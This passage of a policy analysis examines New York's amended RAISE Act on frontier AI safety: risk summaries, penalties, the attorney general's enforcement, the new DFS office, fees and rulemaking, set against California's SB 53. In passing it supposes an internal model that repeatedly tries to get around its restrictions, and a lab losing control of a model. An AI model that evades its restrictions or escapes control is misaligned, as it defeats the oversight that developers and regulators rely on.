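The June text treated internal use as deployment. The amended text instead requires each large frontier developer to send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months. A developer can request a different schedule, but the office must agree. SB 53 imposes a similar duty but lets the developer set a different schedule itself.

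The summaries could reveal problems that never become reportable incidents. If a company's assessment found that an internal model had repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions, the state should learn of it within a few months, even if nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. New York's office may also share these summaries with other agencies, while California's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that limit such sharing, because internal models are among the most likely sources of information that matters to national security.

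The main weakness of this section is that it requires a developer to summarize "any" assessments it has carried out, without setting a minimum number or standard for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind can give companies an incentive to assess less. The duty to follow a published framework partly offsets that incentive, since a developer that promises monthly assessments and then stops them would be breaking its framework.

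### Reporting under an equivalent federal rule

The amended text also accounts for possible federal reporting rules. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and has reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's. The June text had no such provision.

A developer that wants to use the federal route must first declare its intent to the office. It then meets New York's incident-reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates New York law. A voluntary federal guidance document could therefore become binding on a developer that chose to rely on it.

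New York took this arrangement from SB 53 but also requires a developer using the federal route to send the office a copy of each required incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. Under California's version, a company could comply by reporting only to federal authorities, and the state might never receive the report.

Designating a federal rule replaces only the duty to report incidents, so developers would still owe New York their frameworks, model reports and quarterly summaries. The office could refuse to designate a federal rule with a 15-day deadline, because it would be hard to call that rule "substantially equivalent" to one with a 72-hour deadline. If the federal government later weakens a designated rule below New York's standard, the office must revoke the designation.

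## Penalties and court orders

A developer that hides an incident or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, a fine that a court can impose without a criminal case. The amendments cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later violation from $30 million to $3 million. They also removed the clause that let the attorney general ask for court orders. Cooley's long list of differences omits this change.

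### The size of the penalties

Governor Hochul's redline set a lower maximum of $1 million for any violation, according to people who had reviewed it and spoke to Dayen of *The American Prospect*. California's SB 53 sets the same limit per violation, with no increase for repeat offenders, according to Counsel Stack's copy of its penalty section, *California § 22757.15* (2026). The final deal set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

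California had made a similar cut. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The vetoed SB 1047 had capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those caps equal the June text's fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, they rise to $100 million and $300 million.

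The table compares the maximum penalties with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, and with a hypothetical annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Text | First violation | Each later violation | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June text | $10 million | $30 million | 2%, then 6% | 0.05%, then 0.15% |
| Governor's redline | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
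| Amended text | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |

The amended penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a first penalty, capped at $1 million, cannot exceed 0.2% of that revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.005%. The June text had no revenue threshold, so its penalties could have taken a much larger share of some companies' revenue. A $10 million penalty would have equaled a quarter of a year's revenue for a well-funded laboratory with $40 million in sales.

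All these figures are maximums. Both New York texts base the amount on the severity of the violation, and neither sets a minimum.

### Counting violations

The most a company could owe depends on how many violations a court finds. If every violation after the first carries the higher maximum, the limit for *n* violations under the amended text is $1 million + $3 million × (*n* − 1). Ten violations could cost up to $28 million, compared with $10 million under SB 53 and $280 million under the June text.

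The amended text does not explain how to count violations. If a company's framework promises an outside security test every month and the company skips six in a row, a court could treat this as one continuing breach or as six. The court would also have to decide when the higher maximum penalty applies, because "subsequent" could mean any violation after the first, or only one that follows a court's finding of an earlier violation.

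| How a court counts the six missed tests | SB 53 | Amended text | June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing breach | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Six breaches, with the higher maximum only after an earlier court finding | $6 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| Six breaches, with the higher maximum from the second | $6 million | $16 million | $160 million |

The wording makes some violations easier to count than others. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", which suggests that each missing document is a separate violation. A developer that skips four quarterly summaries has probably committed four violations. The rule on false statements refers to "a statement", so an executive who repeats a false claim in ten interviews may have committed ten violations. Breaches of a framework are the hardest to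 count, because one framework can contain dozens of promises.

The amended text probably does not treat each day of delay as a new violation. It sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register with the new state office, so the Legislature would likely have written a daily penalty for delay if it had intended one.

A company can also break several rules in one episode. Suppose it skips a test that its framework requires, announces that it ran the test, and then fails to report a critical safety incident that the test would have prevented. The attorney general could allege a breach of the framework, a false statement and an unreported incident, with a combined maximum penalty of $7 million. The company would probably argue that the first two are a single violation because it lied only to cover up the skipped test. That argument looks weak because the law lists the two acts separately.

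### What the attorney general can punish

In the June text, as the New York State Senate printed it, the penalties apply to any violation of section 1421, which contains all of a developer's duties. The amended text lists the acts that can lead to a penalty. The attorney general can sue when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the law requires, or produces one that does not comply
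- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report an incident as required
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

New York took this list almost word for word from SB 53. It covers most, but not all, of what a large frontier developer must do.

| Conduct | June text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing no safety document | Penalty | Penalty |
| Using inadequate safeguards | Penalty | Penalty only if the framework promised better |
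| Reporting an incident late | Penalty | Penalty |
| Making a careless false statement about catastrophic risk | No penalty unless the developer knew it was false | Penalty |
| Destroying records that the law says to keep | Penalty | Not on the list |
| Skipping the yearly review | Penalty | Not on the list, but may breach the framework |

The gap for records could make it harder to prove that a published document was misleading. The attorney general may need the passages that the developer redacted, but if the developer destroys them before the five-year retention period ends, no item on the list clearly applies. Courts can punish a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that would not help if the developer destroyed the passages before then.

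The yearly review is less of a problem because a framework must explain how the company revisits and updates it. A company that never does so will usually have broken its own framework. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives failure to update a framework as an example of an SB 53 violation, although California's list does not mention updates either.

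### Duties without a stated penalty

The list covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the amended text sets no civil penalty for breaching those duties. Davis Polk likewise describes the enforcement powers of the attorney general and the new office as applying to large frontier developers.

If a laboratory with $40 million in sales lost control of a frontier model, two people died, and the laboratory never reported the incident, the attorney general could not seek a penalty under the amended text. Under the June text, the laboratory could have faced a $10 million penalty if it had spent enough on computing to count as a large developer.

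SB 53 has the same gap. Sparing small companies from large fines is reasonable, but the severity test already lets a court set a low fine, and lawmakers could also have given smaller developers a lower maximum. The duties may still have some effect without a penalty, since many companies follow the law on their lawyers' advice and investors often ask companies to promise that they comply. A company in a crisis has less reason to care about its lawyers' advice or its promises to investors.

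### The missing power to seek court orders

Under the June text, the attorney general could ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as a penalty. An injunction is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as publishing a missing protocol or withdrawing a model. A declaratory judgment states what the law requires in a dispute, without ordering anyone to pay. In the New York State Senate's print of the amended text, the corresponding section authorizes only "a civil action to recover a civil penalty".

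General New York law may fill much of the gap. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business's repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. It also lets her subpoena records and seek restitution and damages. Attorneys general have long used this power to enforce other statutes, including ones that do not mention injunctions. Courts can also issue declaratory judgments under the state's ordinary rules of civil procedure, so losing that part of the clause probably matters less.

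The amended text supports this route, because section 1424 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes section 63(12). A developer could argue that the Legislature deliberately removed the power to seek injunctions and that a court should not restore it through another statute. But the deletion is weak evidence that lawmakers meant to limit a general power they never mentioned, because the two sides replaced the whole article with California's wording, and SB 53's penalty section has no injunction clause. No court has yet considered the question.

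Even if section 63(12) applies, it is narrower than the deleted clause in the June text, which allowed an injunction for a single violation. Section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent conduct. A framework that stays unpublished for months should qualify as persistent, but a single late incident report might not. Section 63(12) also treats conduct that affects more than one person as repeated, which would help the attorney general in a case about a false public statement.

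An injunction under the amended text would also achieve less, because a court can only order a company to obey the law as it stands. Without the ban on unsafe releases, the attorney general could seek an order to withdraw a dangerous model only if its release broke some other rule, most likely a promise in the company's framework. The company might then publish a weaker framework and ask the court to lift the order.

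Unlike the amended text's own penalties, Section 63(12) applies to businesses of any size. A smaller frontier developer that repeatedly fails to report incidents could therefore face a court order, though not a penalty under the RAISE Act.

Attorney General Letitia James might also use New York's law on unfair business practices. A recent amendment lets the attorney general, but not private parties, sue over unfair or abusive conduct. It also removes a limit set by courts, which had confined her cases to conduct that was aimed at consumers or affected the public at large (Orrick, 2026). She might use the law against a developer of any size that misled a business customer about a model's dangers. James has presented it mainly as a tool against hidden fees and abusive billing, so a case about catastrophic risk would be a new use.

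### Private lawsuits

Neither version of the RAISE Act lets customers, competitors, advocacy groups or other private persons sue over a violation, even if the attorney general decides not to act. A watchdog like the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in California, could only publish its findings or send the attorney general a complaint.

Victims can still bring ordinary negligence suits, and the law may help them. A company's published framework records the precautions it considered necessary, so a victim's lawyer could use the company's failure to take them as evidence of carelessness.

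Steptoe notes that California's SB 53 lets whistleblowers inside a company sue if it retaliates against them. New York's law does not allow this kind of private suit.

### Whether the penalties can deter

Berman and Oberfield called the new maximums "modest" when Hochul signed the act. Whether they are too low depends on how much a company gains by breaking the law and how likely the state is to catch it.

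Suppose a developer's framework requires another month of safety work, and the delay would cost $50 million in lost sales. If the developer releases the model anyway and has a 50% chance of paying the maximum first penalty, the expected penalty is $500,000 under the amended text and $5 million under the June text. Releasing early is profitable under either text. Under the June text, an order to withdraw the model was a more serious threat than the penalty, because it would have taken away the gain. For decisions like this one, losing the express power to seek injunctions may matter more than the tenfold cut in penalties.

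The penalties are better suited to duties that take little effort, such as reporting incidents. A report can be a few sentences long, and no sensible company would risk a $1 million penalty to avoid writing one. A company that stayed silent would do so for fear of bad publicity. The law reduces that fear by keeping incident reports confidential, while a lawsuit over a hidden incident would be public.

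Reputation could therefore deter companies more than the penalties do. Steptoe warns clients that they could lose goodwill among AI users if they violate SB 53. If a court found that a company had misled the public about biological weapons, hospitals, banks and government agencies could stop buying from it, and their contracts may be worth far more than $3 million. But reputation deters companies only if violations become public and customers can switch to another developer. If several leading developers have broken promises, customers have less reason to leave any one of them.

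The higher maximum for later violations helps most against a company that treats the first penalty as a cost of doing business. If courts count each broken promise separately, a developer that breaks ten a year could owe up to $28 million in the first year and $30 million in the next. The $30 million would be 6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only 0.15% for one with $20 billion.

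### The attorney general's AI unit

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so enforcement depends largely on her staff. On 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the law takes effect, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. James wrote in her newsletter, *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026), that the unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology.

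StateScoop reports that, besides its work on the RAISE Act, the unit will help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children and the distribution of intimate images. It will also develop policy proposals and give technical advice to investigators elsewhere in the office. EconoTimes reported that the unit was hiring when James announced it.

The unit will need ways to find violations that companies do not disclose. In September, James's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Tips from employees could be especially useful for proving that a company did not follow its framework, since outsiders rarely know which tests it skipped.

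## The new state office, registration and fees

The attorney general can sue over most violations, but companies will deal more often with a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Neither the June text nor California's SB 53 created such an office or required AI companies to register with the state and pay for their own oversight.

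The act does not name the office. Governor Hochul called it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, and announced it in her 2026 State of the State address, according to WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The sponsors' press release from the New York State Senate lists the office among the protections that go beyond California's and describes its job as enforcing the law, but the office can penalize companies only over registration and fees. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's other requirements.

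### A financial regulator in charge

Under the June text, the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would have received companies' safety documents and incident reports but would have had no power to make rules. Lawyers who spoke to the Cybersecurity Law Report thought the move to DFS could matter a great deal. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine called DFS "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". His firm notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

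Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, expected DFS to have a "supervisory mindset" closer to that of a banking regulator. He thought it would enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously, but found it harder to predict how it would handle vaguer standards, such as which incidents companies must report.

Bank regulators can send examiners into a bank and revoke its license, but the RAISE Act gives the new office neither power over AI developers.

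### The disclosure statement

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Under the New York State Senate's print of the amended text, the statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- certain owners
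- three contact people, who are there to answer inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

Davis Polk points out that DFS can ask for more, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires.

A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is someone who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. A publicly traded company needs to list only those who own at least 50%.

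Suppose the main investors in a private developer hold 30%, 12%, 6% and 4%. The company lists the first three, plus a fund that sold an 8% stake three years ago. If the company later goes public and nobody owns half of it, its next statement need not list any owners. Federal securities rules would still require most holders of more than 5% of its voting shares to identify themselves, which limits how much information the state loses.

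A laboratory wholly owned by a listed company is harder to classify, because it is closely held but its ultimate parent is publicly traded, so both rules seem to apply. The statement would name the parent either way, but under the 5% rule it might also have to name the parent's largest shareholders, as indirect owners of the laboratory. The office could settle this in the form it designs.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. For example, if a private company files in December 2026 and an investor buys 10% of it in May 2027, the company must file again that May rather than wait until December 2028.

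The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The Freedom of Information Law exemption for incident reports does not cover disclosure statements, so a journalist could request the ownership information, and the state could withhold it only under the law's general exceptions.

Outsiders can see from the list that a company is missing, although it may be absent for an innocent reason, such as revenue below $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents to the state but do not register, so the state will have no list of them and may not know that some of them exist.

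### How companies share the costs

Large frontier developers pay all direct and indirect costs of administering the act, in "pro rata shares". DFS already charges the banks and insurers it supervises for its expenses. The fees let the office pay for specialist staff without competing for state budget money each year, but the act sets no cap on the fees.

It also does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Hochul's September announcement gave no amounts, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026).

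The choice of method could greatly change a company's bill. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three companies register. Company A is a conglomerate that operates five frontier models and has $300 billion in revenue, $10 billion of it from AI. Company B operates four frontier models and earns $19 billion, all from AI. Company C operates one and earns $1 billion, also all from AI.

| Method | Company A | Company B | Company C |
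|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| By total revenue | $5.625 million | $356,250 | $18,750 |
| By AI revenue | $2 million | $3.8 million | $200,000 |
| By number of frontier models | $3 million | $2.4 million | $600,000 |

Company C's bill is more than 100 times larger with equal shares than with shares based on total revenue, but at $2 million it is still only 0.2% of the company's revenue. The total-revenue method matches the registration test, which counts the revenue of affiliates, but it makes Company A pay almost the whole cost of the office because of revenue from businesses unrelated to AI.

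The amount each company pays also depends on how many others register. With equal shares, each would pay $1 million if six companies registered and $3 million if two did.

### The daily penalty

The office may fine a company $1,000 a day, without going to court, for failing to file a statement or to correct false information in one. It must first give notice and hold a hearing. For unpaid fees, it may charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed".

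The law's text applies the daily penalty only to missing statements and false information, though Davis Polk describes it as also covering late payment. It is unclear whether the charge for unpaid fees is the debt itself or an additional penalty of the same amount. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as recovery of the debt.

A company that files 100 days late and owes $500,000 in fees would pay a $100,000 fine plus the $500,000. If the charge is a separate penalty, the company would pay another $500,000. If the charge is only the unpaid fees, a company that files on time but pays late would owe nothing extra, although the act bars it from operating a frontier model in New York until it has paid.

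The daily penalty is small for companies of this size. A full year without a statement costs $365,000, about 0.07% of $500 million in revenue. But the company may also face a claim from the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The law firm Wiley Rein counts a missing disclosure statement as one of these violations in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

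### What the office can require by rule

The office's most important power may be its authority under section 1429 to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Davis Polk notes that the office must first give the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment. The office could use these rules to define unclear terms, such as "loss of control", or to explain how much detail a framework needs.

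Section 1429 also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines they would help safety and transparency. The section gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. The second example could mean either that companies must share their plans and protocols or that someone must plan how to share information.

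A developer could argue that the word "consider" lets the office study new requirements but that only the Legislature can impose them. Morrison Foerster reads the section as letting the office impose them. This is the more natural reading, because a government office does not need a statute's permission to study requirements.

After an incident, for example, the office could give a developer 30 days to explain how it detected the problem, what caused it and what it has changed. The power also covers publication, so the office could arguably make the developer publish that account. The confidentiality clause would not prevent this, since it only exempts the state from releasing the reports it holds.

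The two main limits are that the additional requirements must concern information and that they must fit the act's purpose, which the legislative findings describe as creating "more transparency". The findings also mention developers' due care, but that is weak support for a rule setting how safe their models must be.

New York's courts also stop agencies from making policy decisions that belong to the Legislature. In *Boreali v Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. A rule reviving the ban on unsafe releases would be even harder to defend, because legislators passed that ban and then repealed it.

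These limits suggest how much of the June text the office could bring back:

| Removed by the amendments | Could a rule restore it? |
|---|---|
| State access to fuller safety documents | Probably, since the act mentions sending frameworks to the office |
| Reports of model theft or failed controls that hurt nobody | Possibly, as an additional reporting duty |
| Test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Partly; the office could ask for methods and results |
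| Full duties for well-funded laboratories with little revenue | Partly; the office could ask them for more information |
| The requirement that protections be reasonable | No |
| The ban on unsafe releases | No |
| Penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million | No |

The wider list of incidents would be the most useful addition, and probably the most contested. The office cannot rewrite the act's definition of a critical safety incident, so it would have to create a separate duty to report incidents that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a dangerous model. Companies could object that the Legislature deliberately dropped such reports. The office could answer that the act allows additional reporting and that reporting thefts clearly improves safety.

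The office could also make a rule asking smaller frontier developers for more information, because section 1429 is not limited to large developers. But the act sets no penalty for smaller developers, so they could ignore such a rule with little consequence.

A 2026 bill suggests what its supporters think needs new legislation. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in late October, would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research. It would also require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate companies' safety practices. Section 1429 does not authorize either measure. The bill would also require quarterly reports on how much of a company's AI research is automated, but it seems the office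 could already require these if it tied them to catastrophic risk.

California's agencies have much less authority than New York's office. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and can designate equivalent federal reporting rules, while its Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions and recommends changes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 does not give the agency in charge broad power to make rules. California would probably need a new law to require the 30-day follow-up report that New York's office could require by rule.

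This flexibility has a drawback for companies. The amendments brought New York's law close to California's, and every additional New York rule would make the two laws less alike.

### The annual report

The office must produce a report each year from 1 January 2028, with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the act that it recommends. The June text required no such report. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish similar totals from 1 January 2027.

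The totals may reveal little. If the office reviewed only one incident in 2027, it might have to leave out most of the details to avoid identifying the company. The act also forbids the office to include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The recommendations could matter more, because the office can ask legislators to change the definition if it finds that companies do not have to report the events it most needs to know about.

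The act requires the office to send the report only to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees, although WRFA-LP describes the report as public. Since the act does not exempt the report from the Freedom of Information Law, people could request a copy even if the office did not post it online.

### Setting up the office in 2026

According to WRFA-LP, Hochul began preparing for the law soon after signing it, and the preparations involved DFS and the state's technology office and homeland security division. On 21 September 2026 she announced that Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time hire, would be the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act.

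Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which Spangler describes as an AI security company, and has taught at Fordham University's law school. That experience is good preparation for running a registration and reporting system, but judging whether a company's tests for biological weapons risks are sound takes different expertise. The office's ability to do that depends largely on whom it hires next. DFS staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and the state expected more full-time staff to join in the following weeks and months.

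Fingerlakes1.com reports that Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent of DFS, said the office was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not expressly require it to review their frameworks. If the office reads the frameworks closely, it could refer weak ones to the attorney general.

At the September event, Hochul also said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. DIGIT could perhaps require companies to disclose whether they have one. Requiring them to build one would go beyond reporting and publication, so it would probably need a new law.

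The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes. That gave large frontier developers just over seven weeks to register before the deadline of 1 January 2027. Two days after the opening, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal was behind a login and that the state's announcement did not name any company that had registered. The act requires the office to publish its list of filers but sets no date for the first list.

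On the day the portal opened, Hochul also announced a state AI testing center. It will independently test frontier systems, conduct scientific research and train safety experts, as Spangler reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). The center could give DIGIT technical help that its own staff cannot provide. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the state access to their models for testing. The act's fees cover only the cost of administering it, so they probably could not pay for a general research center.

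### Sharing reports with other states

The choice of a financial regulator could also help New York share confidential safety reports with other states. In Lawfare in September 2026, Narayan proposed doing so through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model reaches the public, because laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. States without a law like New York's have few ways to learn about such models.

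The plan would not need new legislation, because the office may already share reports with other governments. Sharing could help even California, which has its own reporting law. If a developer took all the time each state allows for reporting, New York could warn California up to 12 days before the developer did.

Confidentiality is the main difficulty. The act's exemption for shared reports cannot change another state's public-records law, so a report that is confidential in New York might be available on request elsewhere. The office must also restrict internal-use reports to authorized people, so it would need agreements on secrecy and access before sharing them.

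A platform for financial regulators might also send the reports to the wrong people. If a banking department received a warning about a stolen model, it would have to forward the warning quickly to officials who could act on it.

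## Whether the law was gutted or strengthened

The sponsors call the amended RAISE Act stronger than California's law, and the new office is one of their main reasons. Critics said Governor Hochul had gutted the act. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compared the law with, and some of the harshest judgments were about the redline, a proposal that never became law.

### Judgments on the redline

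In December 2025, within days of the redline, Dayen wrote of Hochul's "gutting" of the act. Dayen objected to the loss of the release ban, the longer reporting deadline, the lower penalties, and the replacement of the required safety protocol with a description of a developer's "general approach".

Lapowsky quoted people who had read the redline, one of whom said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. A source also saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it. According to Axios, a person familiar with the talks said the redline had dropped the requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm.

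The final deal addressed some of these complaints within two weeks. It brought back the 72-hour deadline, raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and required companies to describe their safety plans in detail. The complaints about the release ban, the revenue test and the shorter list of reportable incidents still apply to the amended text.

Dayen also blamed industry money. The investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running advertisements against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. But supporters of the bill raised money for Hochul too, including $250,000 at a fundraiser Bores held, according to Lapowsky. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources added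 that the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the June text's wording to California's. The lobbying may explain why Hochul wanted a rewrite, but it doesn't show how much weaker the law became.

### Judgments on the final deal

City & State New York called the deal "watered down" in its headline, but the article also listed what lawmakers had won back. In the same article, Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, said it was credible to call the act "the strongest law in the country". Bores said the sponsors had "moved it beyond SB 53". In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, Hochul instead stressed how much the two states' laws had in common, calling the result "a unified benchmark".

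Outside groups praised the deal for different reasons. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, called the signing a "key victory" over the technology companies' lobbying. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the changes themselves, because aligning New York's law with California's SB 53 would reduce "patchwork policy".

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Dayen wrote that OpenAI had helped to weaken the California bill. Both companies had to comply with SB 53 from January 2026 anyway, so complying with a New York law based on the same text would cost them less than complying with the June text.

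Some of the praise was confusing about what Hochul had signed. The sponsors' press release, published by the New York State Senate, credited "the new law" with an office in the Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill signed that day contained neither provision. Both came from the agreed rewrite, which the release did not mention, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Tech Oversight Project also attributed the office to the bill that passed in June.

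The San Francisco Public Press published the most detailed criticism in early 2026, while the amendments were still before the Legislature. It described a "move to gut and rewrite" the act and judged New York's and California's laws "nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect". Its best-known figure, a 95% match with California's text, covers the "industry-friendly provisions" that New York took from SB 53. The figure therefore measures how closely New York copied those passages, not how much of the amended law comes from California. The sections on registration, fees and rulemaking have no counterpart in SB 53.

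Critics also made errors that overstated the law's strength. City & State New York wrote that companies would only have to warn about unsafe models in their safety plans. Edwards (2026) repeated this claim in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. The amended text requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments, not to give a warning, and a company can write that summary without calling its model unsafe.

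### Four baselines

Whether the amended law looks weaker or stronger depends on the text it is compared with. The table compares it with three others. The details of the redline come from press reports.

| Subject | Against the June text | Against the redline | Against SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe releases | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Well-funded companies with little revenue | Weaker | Same | Same |
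| Range of incidents to report | Mostly weaker | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reports | Same | Stronger | Stronger |
| Penalties for repeat violations | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |
| Detail required in safety plans | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| State office with power to make rules | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Whistleblower protection | Same (none) | Unclear | Weaker |

Those who called the law gutted were mostly comparing it with the June text, while Gounardes and Bores were comparing it with California's SB 53. New York's law is stronger than SB 53 on four of the eight subjects and weaker on one. Calling it the "strongest in the country" was still generous in December 2025, because SB 53 was about to take effect, New York's law would not take effect for another year, and California protected whistleblowers. Illinois has since enacted a law that requires independent audits,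 which neither New York nor California does.

The fourth baseline is no law at all, and almost any version of the act looks good compared with that. But by December 2025 the largest developers were going to have to comply with SB 53 with or without a New York law, which is why Lapowsky's source could see so little value in the redline.

The June text is a fair baseline only if it could have become law. MultiState reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers did not accept California's text. If she meant it, insisting on the June text would probably have left New York with no law. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view".

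After Hochul signed the June text into law, lawmakers could still have kept it by refusing to pass the amendments. But that would have meant breaking an agreement with a governor whose signature they needed on every later bill, including any to strengthen this law. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that failing to pass the rewrite by 19 March would mean lawmakers were "not doing our jobs correctly".

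Critics of the June text make the same comparison but reach the opposite judgment. Anyone who shares the Reason Foundation's objections to the ban would consider its removal an improvement to the law.

### Whether copying California adds anything

Lapowsky set out the argument that a New York copy of SB 53 would be redundant. States often copy each other's privacy laws, and each copy gives new rights to that state's residents. SB 53 instead regulates how companies behave, and a safety framework published to comply with California's law is already available to people in every other state. A New York copy would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations.

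A second enforcer makes action against a broken safety promise more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each state's attorney general has a 30% chance of pursuing one. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. The real gain would be smaller, because the same weak evidence would discourage both. But the two states can also interpret the same wording differently. California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, and New York's office could reach another conclusion about a similar case.

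New York's law may also cover developers outside California that SB 53 does not, and it would stay in force if California's legislature weakened SB 53.

The redundancy argument was therefore stronger against the redline than it is against the final deal. A large developer that already complies with SB 53 must now also register in New York, pay fees, add detail to its framework and report incidents within three days instead of 15. It may also face further reporting rules from the new office. But the argument still holds for a developer's most important decision, which is whether to release a model. Neither state's law sets a safety standard for release, so a company that may release a model under SB 53 will rarely have to hold it back because of New York's law.

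### Whether matching laws make a national standard

Hochul and Tech:NYC both presented alignment with California as a substitute for a federal law that Congress had not passed. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly called SB 53 "a template for the nation" in January 2026 and boasted that New York had adopted California's approach, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

Federal proposals in 2026 gave this argument some support, since similar state laws had given Congress wording it could borrow. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk used the same thresholds as the state laws (more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). LawAI, a legal research group,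 also found the draft's transparency and reporting duties similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The same draft shows the risk in the strategy. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer's policy blueprint from the same week also called for this sequence, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the state laws and then override the states. Under such a plan, New York would find it harder to recover the terms it gave up in December 2025, because it could no longer add them itself.

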